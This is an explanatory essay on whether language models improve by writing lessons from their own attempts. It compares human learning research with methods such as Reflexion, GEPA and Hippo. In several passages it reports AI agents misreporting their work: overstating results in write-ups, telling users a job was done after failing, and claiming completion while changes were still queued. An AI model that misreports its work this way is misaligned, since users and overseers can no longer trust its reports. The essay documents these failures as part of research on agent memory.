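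Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are poor evidence of invention. The loss was easy to measure, so a checkable goal was not enough for the models to invent an equally good method.

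In November Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that no model met the standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but the gap between these two models suggests that benchmarks fail to measure something that matters at work.

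The models' mistakes in research tasks bear on Karpathy's proposal. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Some of these mistakes are to be expected from a system that seldom reviews its work, and asking it for a review might help. But a model that cannot tell which of two pieces of work is better will also draw bad lessons from comparing them.

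## How much of human learning comes from reflection?

Reflection often helps people learn, but the experiments don't show that it is the main way they learn. Its value depends on how much practice it replaces and what feedback people already get. People also learn a lot from reward alone, sometimes without being able to say what they have learned.

Karpathy's claim that people improve mainly by reviewing their work rests on an old idea in education. Lafayette College's *Improve Your Learning* summarises the four-stage learning cycle that David Kolb described in 1984. A person has an experience, reviews it, draws a general conclusion and tests the conclusion in a new situation, which provides the next experience. The algorithm Karpathy sketched has nearly the same steps. But Kolb's cycle is a theory, and testing it requires comparing people who reflect with people who spend the same time on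 something else, preferably more practice.

### Reflection against more practice

*Learning by Thinking* (Di Stefano, Gino and colleagues, 2014) compared reflection with more practice. In one laboratory experiment, adults recruited online searched grids of numbers for two that added up to 10. After a practice round, the researchers randomly assigned them to spend three minutes writing about their strategies, doing more puzzles or watching a cooking video. The people who reflected then solved more puzzles than either of the other groups. Education Week (2014) puts their advantage over people who had not reflected at 18 percent. But the people who did more puzzles performed no better than those who watched the video, so the experiment compared reflection with practice that had almost no benefit on this task.

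The team also ran a field experiment at a company in India that provides customer support. Some new employees spent the last 15 minutes of the training day writing down at least two key lessons, while others kept practising. Those who reflected scored 20 percent higher on the final test according to Todesco's *Thinking About It Beats Repeating It*, or 23 percent higher according to Education Week. A third group wrote for ten minutes and explained their lessons to a colleague for five, and did about as well as those who only wrote.

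That is a surprisingly large effect for a change to about 3 percent of an eight-hour day, and the study's design makes it hard to be sure of the cause. The company trained people in groups of 10 to 25, and everyone in a group was in the same condition. Todesco mentions about a hundred trainees, or at most ten groups, so one good instructor could have caused much of the difference.

Another reason for caution is that Harvard revoked the tenure of one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, in May 2025 after concluding that she had manipulated data in at least four studies (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). Gino denies any misconduct, and GBH News does not say which studies Harvard meant. By 2023 Di Stefano and colleagues had expanded their paper to ten experiments with 4,340 participants, but a replication by a separate team would be more convincing.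 In the expanded paper, reflection helped mostly at the start of learning, once people had enough experience to reflect on.

*Systematic metacognitive reflection helps people discover far-sighted decision strategies* (Becker, Wirzberger and colleagues, 2023) found a similar early benefit in an experiment with a preregistered analysis. The 257 participants planned a spider's route across a web, paying a dollar for each reward they uncovered before moving. Rewards at the end of a route varied far more than those near the start, so the best strategy was to look at the end first. After every third round, half of the participants saw their recent average scores and answered questions about how they had planned, why it had worked out that way and what they would do next.

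Between rounds 3 and 7, the quality of planning rose by 2.6 points a round with reflection and 1.0 without. People who started with poor strategies benefited most. Reflection also made people change strategy more often (2.5 times on average, against 1.8 without it), so it may help partly by getting people to try something else.

But the participants who reflected took 30 minutes to finish, while those who kept playing took under 13. In half an hour, the second group could have played about 50 rounds instead of 21, and they were still improving when they stopped. The experiment shows that people learn more from each round when they reflect, which Karpathy's argument depends on, but it doesn't show whether reflection is the best use of the time.

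*Benefit or Bottleneck*, by a Carnegie Mellon University team including Paulo Carvalho and Michael Asher, did hold the time fixed. Adults practised the programming language Python and received personalised feedback from an AI on every answer. Half of them also had to explain in writing what had gone wrong. Both groups had only eight minutes, according to the university's *Reflection Prompts Can Slow Down Learning, CMU Study Shows*. Reflection cut the amount of practice by 40 percent without making each exercise more useful. Those who only practised did better at the end of the session, and the two groups did not differ significantly on a test of applying what they had learned to new problems.

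The results may differ because Becker's participants saw only their scores and had to work out for themselves what they had done wrong, while the Python learners had already read an explanation of each mistake, so writing their own probably added little. If that is right, reflection should help most when feedback is only a score, as it is in RLVR. A randomised trial with 1,002 biology students complicates this account. Detailed feedback worked no better than telling students whether they were right, and requiring them to reflect seemed to matter more than either kind of feedback.

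### Debriefs

Soldiers, pilots and medical teams often review an exercise together soon after it ends. In these debriefs, or after-action reviews, they compare what they expected with what happened and agree on what to change. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples in a 2013 meta-analysis and found that debriefs improved performance by d = 0.67, where d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. They call this a 25 percent improvement, which doesn't mean that people get a quarter more done but that an average performer would move from the middle of the comparison group to above 75 percent of it.

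Leaving out three extreme results lowers the estimate to 0.54. The effect was also smaller when researchers measured performance objectively (0.58) than when someone rated it (1.07). *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) found an effect of 0.79 across 61 studies, but it counted a wider range of outcomes, including attitudes such as confidence.

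These are large effects for sessions that lasted about 18 minutes on average. They are weaker evidence for reflection itself, because a debrief also includes feedback. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli required at least one source of information besides the learner's own view, such as a colleague, an observer or a video, and excluded solitary reflection such as keeping a diary. Many of the studies did not assign people at random, and the control groups typically skipped the debrief without spending that time on extra practice.

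Outside help seems to matter. Debriefs with a facilitator had an effect of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without one, though the latter figure comes from just two samples. In Keiser and Arthur's analysis, reviews worked better with an objective record of what had happened. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of their results, adds that teams do better when they lead their own reviews, while individuals do better when an expert leads. A language model that reviews its own attempts has the advantage that its context can hold a complete record of them, but in Karpathy's sketch it works alone, with no expert to lead the review.

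### Explaining the material to oneself

People can also reflect while they are still learning. In self-explanation, a learner stops to work out why a step in a solution is correct or how a new fact fits with what came before. Michelene Chi and colleagues tested this in 1994 with a passage about blood circulation. Fourteen schoolchildren explained each sentence to themselves, while ten others read the passage twice. Scores rose by 32 percent among the children who explained and 22 percent among those who reread.

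Bisra and colleagues combined 69 such comparisons in 2018 and found an average effect of g = 0.55 (g is a version of d that corrects for small samples). The effect varied with the kind of prompt. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists an effect of 0.87 for prompts to conceptualise the material, 0.68 for prompts to explain it and 0.42 for prompts to justify an answer. Prompts about the learner's own understanding had an effect of only 0.19, which was not statistically significant. The Psychologist suggests that such prompts don't make students connect the ideas they are supposed to learn. Only three studies tested them, but if the pattern holds, asking why a particular step worked should teach more than asking how the work is going.

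In mathematics, self-explanation reliably improves scores on tests taken immediately afterwards. There is much less evidence that the gains last or appear in ordinary classrooms.

### What brains learn from reward

Karpathy said people might use reinforcement learning for motor skills but doubted that they use it to solve problems. Neuroscientists have found a signal in the brain that closely resembles one used in reinforcement learning. Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys that were given drops of juice. The neurons fired when the juice was unexpected. Once the monkeys had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the neurons fired at that cue instead of at the juice. If the juice then didn't come, their activity dropped at the moment it was due.

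In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained this pattern with an equation from reinforcement learning:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received at this moment, V is the future reward the animal expects, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error. If a monkey expects one unit of juice and gets it, δ is zero. If it expects the juice and gets nothing, δ is −1, and if it gets the juice without expecting any, δ is +1. When a cue raises the animal's expectations, δ is positive before any juice arrives.

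GRPO's advantage is also a reward minus an expectation, but GRPO computes it only after the attempt ends. The brain's signal can come partway through, as soon as the expected reward rises or falls. This is more like training with a value model. So if the 1997 account is right, brains use reinforcement learning with better credit assignment than GRPO's.

Later experiments showed that the signal can cause learning. Rats that already know a tone predicts sugar normally learn nothing about a light that appears with the tone, because the sugar doesn't surprise them. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) switched on the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, and the rats then learned about the light as well. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) dispute the equation, arguing that dopamine in mice fits better with a process that works backward from a reward to its causes. Such a process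 would resemble review, but without words.

Reward can also teach people things they cannot put into words. Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire (1996) asked people to forecast rain or sunshine from cards that were only loosely related to the weather, and told them after each guess whether it was right. Patients with amnesia improved at about the normal rate, although they remembered little about the training. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, remembered the training but did not improve at first. The task is far simpler than proving a theorem, but it requires judgement rather than movement, so the experiment is evidence that this kind of learning extends beyond motor skills.

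### Replay during sleep

Sleep resembles the last step of Karpathy's algorithm, which moves lessons into the weights. The hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores recent experiences, contains cells that fire when a rat is in a particular place. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported in 1994 that cells which had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Researchers later found that the brain replays whole routes in order, many times faster than the rat ran them. Replay seems to help learning, since rats learned a maze more slowly when Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues (2009) interrupted the bursts of brain activity in which replay occurs.

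According to an influential theory, the hippocampus learns quickly from single events and then replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly. Mixing old and new memories lets the cortex learn new material without overwriting what it has already learned. In Karpathy's sketch, text in the context corresponds to the hippocampus and the weights correspond to the cortex.

The main difference is that a sleeping rat replays pieces of the experience itself, whereas Karpathy's model would first turn its experience into advice. Replay is closer to an older technique in which game-playing programs store past moves and train on them repeatedly. But sleep may sometimes help people find a general rule. Ullrich Wagner and colleagues (2004) gave people number problems with a hidden shortcut, and more than twice as many discovered it after a night's sleep as after the same time awake. That looks more like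 forming a lesson than storing one, but the experiment did not show that replay was responsible.

### When people draw the wrong lesson

A review is useful only if it identifies the right cause, and people are often bad at this. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

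Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment in which people had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to set one of them swinging. When the experimenter casually brushed against a cord and made it swing, many people solved the problem within a minute, but fewer than a third of them credited the hint. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour from general beliefs about what causes what, much as an observer would. Such an explanation can be correct, since general beliefs often are, but it can sound just as convincing when it is wrong. A person who draws a lesson from a wrong explanation will repeat the error.

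Putting a skill into words can also interfere with it. Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson (2008) had golfers practise a putt and then either describe their technique in detail or do an unrelated verbal task. The better golfers who described their technique needed about twice as many attempts to return to their earlier standard as those who did the unrelated task. Describing their technique did little harm to the weaker golfers. This fits the idea that reflection is most useful early on, before a skill becomes automatic.

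### Why people learn new games so quickly

Video games offer a striking comparison of how quickly people and machines learn. DeepMind's DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of play. The professional player it was compared with had about two hours of practice. Pedro Tsividis and colleagues (2017) found in *Human Learning in Atari* that ordinary people make rapid progress in a few minutes.

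People bring a lot of knowledge to a new game, so reflection may not explain all of the difference. They expect ladders to be for climbing and spikes to be dangerous. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by changing a simple game so that its objects no longer looked or behaved as people expected. People took more than twenty minutes to finish the changed game, compared with about two for the original. They could reflect just as well in both versions, so most of their speed in the original came from knowledge they already had, or from reasoning that depended on it.

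Tsividis and colleagues later built a program with some of this knowledge. It starts with general assumptions about objects, movement and goals, infers the rules of a new game from what happens on the screen, and uses those rules to plan its moves. In 2021 they reported that, across 90 games, it learned about as efficiently as the 300 people they compared it with. The program doesn't write a review of a finished attempt, but it does revise the rules it has inferred, and it learns from everything on the screen, not just the score.

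Even built-in knowledge of this sort turned out not to be essential. Also in 2021, a program called EfficientZero beat the average human score on a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves and used those predictions to plan, without reviewing its play in words. The old gap between people and DQN is therefore poor evidence that machines need reflection. A better test would have people play disguised games with and without prompts to reflect. This would measure the effect of reflection while limiting the help from prior knowledge.

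### Both kinds of learning at once

Even in simple tasks, people combine different ways of learning. Anne Collins and Michael Frank (2012) had people learn by trial and error which button went with each picture. With only two pictures, people learned almost immediately, because they could hold the answers in working memory. With six, they learned more slowly and relied more on gradual learning from reward. So in an experiment that seems to involve only reinforcement learning, a good deal of the learning can be closer to in-context learning.

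Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) more directly separated reasoning about a task from learning by reward. Their participants chose between two options, A and B. A usually led to one pair of pictures and B to another, but the destinations were swapped about 30 percent of the time. Some pictures were more likely than others to pay out money. Suppose someone chooses A, gets the pair that B usually leads to, and wins. Simple reinforcement makes A more attractive, because A came before the win. Someone who thinks about how the task works should choose B next time, because B is more likely to lead back to the winning picture. Participants' choices reflected both. Ross Otto and colleagues (2013) found that people relied more on simple reinforcement when they had to do a second task at the same time.

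No experiment has measured what share of all human learning comes from reflection, and reasoning about a task is different from writing a review of it. The balance between learning from reward and learning through explicit thought appears to depend on the task. People rely more on reward when the pattern is hard to put into words or when they have little attention to spare, and more on explicit thought when they can work out how the task is structured. Karpathy is probably right that a bare score leaves out much of what people learn from an attempt, but wrong if he means that people solve problems without reinforcement learning.

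## Can a model improve by writing lessons for itself?

On many kinds of task, models that write lessons after some attempts and read them before later ones often do considerably better, with no change to their weights. Lessons help most when success depends on something that fits in a few sentences, such as where to find a setting on a website. But models also write wrong lessons, and a model that reads a wrong lesson before every task can fail at work it used to do correctly.

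The methods in question follow Karpathy's sketch but leave out its optional last step, which moves lessons into the weights.

### Trying the same task again

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. A language model attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a model reads the transcript and the score and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The system adds this reflection to the context for the next attempt. It kept only the last one to three reflections because models at the time had short context windows.

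The team tested it with GPT-3 on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. Over 12 rounds, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. An agent that started again after each failure without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points behind. It often acted as if it was carrying an object it had never picked up, and took many pointless steps as a result. The reflecting agent usually caught this mistake when it reviewed the failed attempt.

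A method that learns from repeated attempts should be compared with plain retrying, because retrying alone can achieve a lot. In *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol without any memory completed 64.3 percent of the tasks on four test websites on an average attempt, but 73.6 percent at least once in eight attempts. Reflexion did beat plain retrying. In a separate test on questions about Wikipedia articles, its reflections also added 8 points beyond the gain from seeing the transcript of the last attempt.

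But Reflexion's lessons applied only to the task that produced them. An agent that had finally found a tomato started its next chore without any lessons from the first. Karpathy wanted general strategies that would help with tasks the model has never seen.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, looked for lessons of this more general kind. Their method starts with a short prompt and two sets of practice tasks, one for learning and one for comparing prompts. It then repeats these steps:

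1. Choose a prompt from the pool of those found so far and run the system with it on three learning tasks. Save everything the system wrote, its scores and any feedback in words.
2. Show this record to a language model, which works out how the prompt contributed to the successes and failures and writes a new version.
3. Run the new version on the same three tasks. If the average score doesn't rise, discard it. If it does, run it on all the comparison tasks and add it to the pool.
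4. Find the prompts that hold the best score on at least one comparison task, and drop any that another prompt matches or beats everywhere. Choose the next one to revise from the rest, favouring those that lead on more tasks.

When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score. If a system uses several prompts for different stages, GEPA revises them in turn.

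The last step keeps the search from getting stuck. Suppose there are ten tasks, and prompt A solves tasks 1 to 8 while prompt B solves only tasks 9 and 10. A search that always revised the best prompt would never return to B, even though B contains the only approach that works on tasks 9 and 10. In the team's experiments, always revising the best prompt averaged 54.9 across four tasks, compared with 61.3 for the full method.

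One of these systems answers questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. After the first search, it gets a summary of the results and has to write a second query. The starting prompt only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version is about a page long and includes the advice "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts", along with an explanation that the missing article is often about something broader that the summary mentions. For example, if the summary gives the population of one parish and the question is about the whole region, the system should search for the region. This is the same sort of text as Anthropic's instruction for counting letters, but a model wrote it after reading its own attempts.

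### The comparison with GRPO

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, compared GEPA with GRPO on four tasks, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. HotpotQA is the question-answering task just described. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. In HoVer, the model must find the articles needed to check a claim, and in PUPA it must get help from an outside model without revealing private details. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each task.

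| Task | Starting score | After GRPO | After GEPA | Attempts GEPA needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,438 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 678 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 6,858 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,157 |

GEPA's average lead over GRPO was originally 10 points. The February 2026 version of the paper adds two sets of mathematics problems, and the average lead falls to 6 points. The largest lead is about 20 points, and GEPA used up to 35 times fewer attempts. GRPO scored higher on one of the added sets, the 2025 AIME, by 38 percent to 32. The team ran each of the 30 AIME problems five times, so the gap is nine answers out of 150 and could be chance. The other added set must have been roughly a tie for the average to be 6 points.

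The two headline figures come from different tasks. On IFBench, GEPA needed 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO, but it led by only about eight answers out of 294, which could be chance. On HotpotQA, it led by 19 points and used a little over a quarter as many attempts as GRPO. GEPA used most of its attempts only to compare prompts. On IFBench, it learned from just 79 of its 678 attempts.

A more serious problem is that GRPO barely improved the model. Its score rose one point on HotpotQA and fell one point on IFBench. The team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each of the 500 training steps used 12 attempts at each of four questions. Agrawal and colleagues write that they accumulated updates for 20 steps before applying them. If these are the same steps, the model changed only 25 times. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used more than 200 times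 as many attempts.

The team tried several settings for GRPO and repeated a shorter version of the HoVer experiment, training all the model's weights instead of using LoRA. GEPA's lead stayed about the same, so LoRA alone doesn't explain the result. But the methods also received different information, so the experiment tests reflection and richer feedback together. On HoVer, the model that rewrote GEPA's prompt got a list of the articles that the search had missed, while GRPO got a score.

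The results are good evidence that rewriting a prompt can beat a modest GRPO run when attempts are limited, but weak evidence about what would happen if a large laboratory trained on the same tasks with millions of attempts.

### Keeping many lessons

Other systems collect lessons in a growing list. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a method from 2025, keeps a "playbook" of separate items and edits it a little at a time. Its developers had found that when a model rewrites a whole collection of advice, the advice tends to become shorter and more generic and to lose useful details.

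*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) compares ACE with the team's own system at IBM. Both were tested on AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, including ones for email, payments and shopping. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, ACE raised the share of tasks completed from 72.0 to 80.4 percent, and IBM's system raised it from 79.8 to 89.3 percent. The team points out that IBM's final score is higher mainly because its agent was better to begin with. The gains are about the same size, but ACE used 634,000 tokens per task, while IBM's system used 263,000.

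The IBM team's results also support the concern raised in ACE about short summaries. The team first asked a model to condense 290 lessons into a small set of rules. It produced 12 sensible rules, which added 2.9 points. Merging only near-duplicates kept 191 lessons and added 9.5 points. Of those 191, 144 came from a single episode each, so a summary would probably have left them out as unimportant.

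A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with a selection of its lessons than with all of them. It completed 39.9 percent of the tasks without lessons, 51.2 percent with all 199 that it had written, and 55.4 percent with about 29 that the system selected for each task. The gap between the last two results is seven tasks out of 168, only slightly more than the difference of about five that the team treats as noise.

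### Training a model to write better lessons

In all these systems, the model that writes the lessons has had no special training for it. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) trained a model to do this with reinforcement learning. One copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempts tasks, and its weights stay fixed. A second copy reads three or five of those attempts and writes a new system prompt. The first copy then repeats the same tasks with that prompt, and the second is rewarded according to the first's success rate. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares eight candidate prompts at a time.

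The team tested the writer on types of tasks it had not seen in training. For example, a writer trained on heating and cleaning chores had to help with cooling chores. In one case, it detected that the actor couldn't work out how to cool a potato, and wrote a prompt that directed the actor to the fridge.

The trained writer beat the untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On average across the 12, the acting model succeeded in about 23 percent of tasks with the starting prompt, 33 percent with the untrained writer's prompts and 39 percent with the trained writer's. The true gain over the starting prompt is probably smaller, because each writer had ten turns and the team reported the score of the writer's best prompt, chosen on the same tasks used to score it. Both writers had this advantage, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

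The skill did not transfer reliably. The team took two writers trained on MiniHack, a maze-like game, and tested them on the household chores. The one that had read five attempts at a time beat the untrained writer on four of six kinds of chore, but the one that had read three at a time did worse than the untrained writer on all six.

In this experiment, reflection and reinforcement learning seem less opposed than the July post suggests. An ordinary outcome reward trains the model to reflect. The reward also provides a check on whether the lessons work, which Karpathy's sketch lacked.

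### Lessons drawn from luck

A model reviewing its own work can draw the wrong lesson because results often depend partly on chance. Suppose a tool has worked in 270 of its last 300 runs and then fails. Its success rate has dropped from 90 percent to 89.7 percent, which is no reason to stop using it. But a model that has to write a lesson from the failure may advise switching to another tool.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested self-written lessons with 11 models in 256 invented situations. Each situation offered two tools for the same job, one that succeeded 80 to 93 percent of the time and another that succeeded 50 to 70 percent of the time. A scripted agent used the better tool, which failed by chance, and the model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool after receiving the lesson, the full record of both tools and the result of the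 last run.

The models chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time with the lesson and 0.4 percent with an irrelevant note in its place. They had the same record in both cases, so the lesson gave them no new evidence.

Some of these choices are defensible. In half of the situations, the record did not state that failures were independent, so a recent failure might have meant that the tool was broken. The effect was about 18 points in those situations and 4 points in the others. When the last run had succeeded, the lesson did almost no harm, and models that read it chose the worse tool only 0.2 percent of the time. The effect also varied widely by model. It was clear in six of the 11, reaching 35 points in one case, and below 10 points in Claude Opus 5.5 and four others.

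Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Adding three sentences that asked the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1 percent. Neither change helped every model enough to meet the study's preset standard.

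Undeserved success can be worse, as Song and colleagues found with an early version of Hippo, a system that learns from groups of attempts. One task on a copy of the code-sharing site GitLab asked which projects with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to. The correct answer was none. The model that wrote the lessons had access to this answer, and its lesson advised answering "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. The agent then retrieved the lesson for three related tasks. Their correct answers were actual projects, but the agent answered "N/A" in all eight attempts at each task.

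The advice was true but left out how to check, and the agent treated it as permission not to check. In a later version, the team hid the answer from the lesson-writer and excluded successes that rested on bad reasoning. The new lesson described how to open the user's projects, sort them by stars and read the counts. The agent then succeeded at the same three tasks in all eight attempts. Because the team made both changes at once, we can't tell which one fixed the problem.

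Such flukes are fairly common. A model judge reviewed 7,937 attempts that WebArena, a collection of tasks on simulated websites, had accepted as correct, and classified 412 as lucky. In 345 of those, the agent had given no answer at all. People who checked a sample of the judge's verdicts agreed with about nine in ten of its "lucky" labels. Replacing the judge with plain success and failure labels lowered Hippo's scores by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website. This also removed the judge's written explanations, so the drop is not entirely due to flukes.

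Counting how often a lesson recurs doesn't solve the problem either. Many of the IBM agent's attempts produced the same rule for lists that arrive one page at a time, which was to keep requesting pages until one has fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it received five items, concluded that it had reached the end and missed the rest. An engineer rewrote the rule to set the limit explicitly and continue until a page comes back empty.

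### Lessons that go out of date

A lesson that is right when a model writes it can also become wrong later. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks with a calendar, a task list and a mail program. An agent first completed one task successfully. The team then changed a detail of the software without announcing it, such as renaming the field for a meeting's participants from "attendees" to "guests". The software still accepted requests in the old form but ignored the outdated part.

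In one set of tests, the program's documentation gave the range of values for a setting but not what they meant, such as whether priority 1 or 4 is the highest. Agents with no experience succeeded 63 percent of the time. Experience with the current version raised that to 100 percent, while experience from before the program changed lowered it to 23 percent.

More surprisingly, agents failed even when they had the correct information. With complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26 to 49 percent of tasks, while beginners succeeded in 88 to 100 percent. The agents with outdated experience did best when their context included the current definition, which listed "guests" as the field, but they still failed about half of the time. Experienced agents consulted the documentation before acting in at most 6 percent of runs. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete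 documentation, they told the user that the job was done.

Xu and colleagues designed the changes to be hard to notice. If the program had rejected the old request, the agent would have been alerted at once. But the situation is plausible, since four of five commercial services in an earlier test ignored unknown fields without reporting an error. The failure occurred with conversation history, memory files, retrieved notes and saved skills, and it got worse as the agent gained experience.

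A simple warning that the program had changed barely helped. An instruction to read the documentation helped only if it appeared next to the user's request and the documentation contained the answer. Checking the stored result after each action worked, but took more than twice as many calls to the model.

The team also gave agents an invented history that included one checking step. Most of the harm disappeared, because the agents copied the check along with everything else. So a lesson might stay useful for longer if it records how to verify a result as well as how to produce it.

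### Keeping the evidence and comparing attempts

Most systems save the lesson and throw away the attempt it came from, so a later model can't check it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 cases where an agent with lessons failed a task it had solved in all three tries without them. A model judge traced 52 percent of these failures to a lesson the agent had followed. The lesson was wrong in 70 cases. In most of the others, it was sound but didn't apply to the task, or the agent misused it.

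In one household game, the agent had to examine an object under a lamp. According to one lesson, the task ended once the object was beside the lit lamp, although the transcript it was based on showed otherwise. The agent followed the lesson and failed a task it could normally do.

The team's system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary and the full transcript of the attempt it came from. The agent reads all the lessons and is told to look up the source when a lesson is vague, conflicts with another or comes from a failure. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without lessons, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. The agent failed 6.5 percent of previously solved tasks with lessons alone and 4.5 percent with the links.

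Agents don't solve the same tasks every time, so those percentages need a baseline. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without lessons, it failed 9.7 percent of the tasks it had usually solved before. Even the unlinked lessons therefore prevented more failures than they caused. Adding links made a good set of lessons somewhat safer and halved the failures caused by wrong or irrelevant lessons.

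Song and colleagues tried a remedy closer to Karpathy's sketch, in which the model reviews several attempts at the same task together. Hippo makes eight attempts, compares them and writes one lesson. It then compares that lesson with similar ones in its store, deletes any that the new one replaces, and states when each applies. The team tested parts of this method with GPT-5.6 Sol on WebArena:

| How the system handles lessons | Tasks completed |
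|---|---|
| No lessons | 64.2% |
| Summarise each attempt separately, keep everything | 61.3% |
| Compare eight attempts, keep everything | 70.1% |
| Compare eight attempts, add and delete lessons (Hippo) | 72.9% |
| Compare eight attempts, rewrite old lessons repeatedly | 54.6% |

Lessons drawn from single attempts lowered performance overall here, but performance improved when the lessons came from comparing attempts. Repeatedly rewriting the lessons gave worse results than having none, which fits the problem that ACE's developers described.

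The comparison helps for much the same reason as in GRPO, where whatever the successes and failures share cancels out. As with GRPO, it helps less when every attempt fails. Lessons from eight failed attempts raised success on later tasks by 3.3 points, compared with 13 points when most attempts had failed but at least one had succeeded. GRPO would have learned nothing from eight failures, so reflection still has an advantage. However, on WebArena, Hippo's judge could see the correct answers and explain what had gone wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the judge couldn't see the correct answers, and Hippo still raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 81.5 to 88.5 percent.

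Deleting lessons matters more as they accumulate. In a sequence of programming tasks, two older methods that mostly add lessons helped at first but eventually did worse than having no memory. After 400 tasks, one had stored 665 lessons and the other 270, while Hippo had 83. Hippo solved 41 of 50 new tasks, compared with 33 for a version that never deleted anything. The team tried only one order of tasks, and 50 is a small test, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

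### Can notes pass on a skill?

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that written notes cannot replace learning by practice. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagined a teacher who instead sends each pupil away after the first mistake, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next pupil, who has never played. No pupil would learn the saxophone by reading the notes, however much the teacher improved them.

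The results contradict the broadest form of the objection. GEPA's prompts are notes of this kind, and the ones it developed with Qwen3-8B also raised the scores of another company's model, GPT-4.1 Mini, by 9 points. But GPT-4.1 Mini could already search, summarise and follow instructions, so it needed only information about what worked on these tasks.

Lessons help much less when a model lacks the underlying ability. The AppWorld benchmark groups variants of a task into scenarios, and an agent completes a scenario only if it solves every variant. On the hardest scenarios, gpt-oss-120b completed 4.8 percent without lessons and 9.5 percent with them. DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, went from 62.5 to 93.8 percent on scenarios of medium difficulty. Jayaram and colleagues concluded that lessons turn near misses into successes but rarely help with tasks a model cannot do at all.

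Like reinforcement learning, lessons mostly make a model more reliable. On the four websites where Song and colleagues measured retries, Hippo's lessons raised average success from 64.3 to 71.8 percent, just below the 73.6 percent that the model reached when given eight tries without them. Lessons sometimes did more. On GitLab, the agent kept following an "invite team members" link that led only to a help page, and it failed four tasks in all eight attempts. With a lesson about where to add members, it succeeded at all four in every attempt. The agent could already click the right button but lacked a fact about the website.

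Patel's analogy therefore works best for skills that are hard to put into words, such as forecasting the weather from ambiguous cards. None of the experiments with written lessons directly tested such a skill. The AIME comes closest, and GRPO beat GEPA on it, but the margin was too small to be conclusive.

A model can fail to follow even a clear and correct note. One of Hippo's lessons covered how to mark products as out of stock in an online shop, and included a warning to wait for confirmation because the shop processes such changes in a queue. The lesson raised the number of successes in eight attempts from zero to four on one later task and from two to six on another. In one of the remaining failures, the agent selected all 16 products, submitted the change and reported that it had finished while the change was still in the queue.

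## Can feedback in words replace a single score as the training signal?

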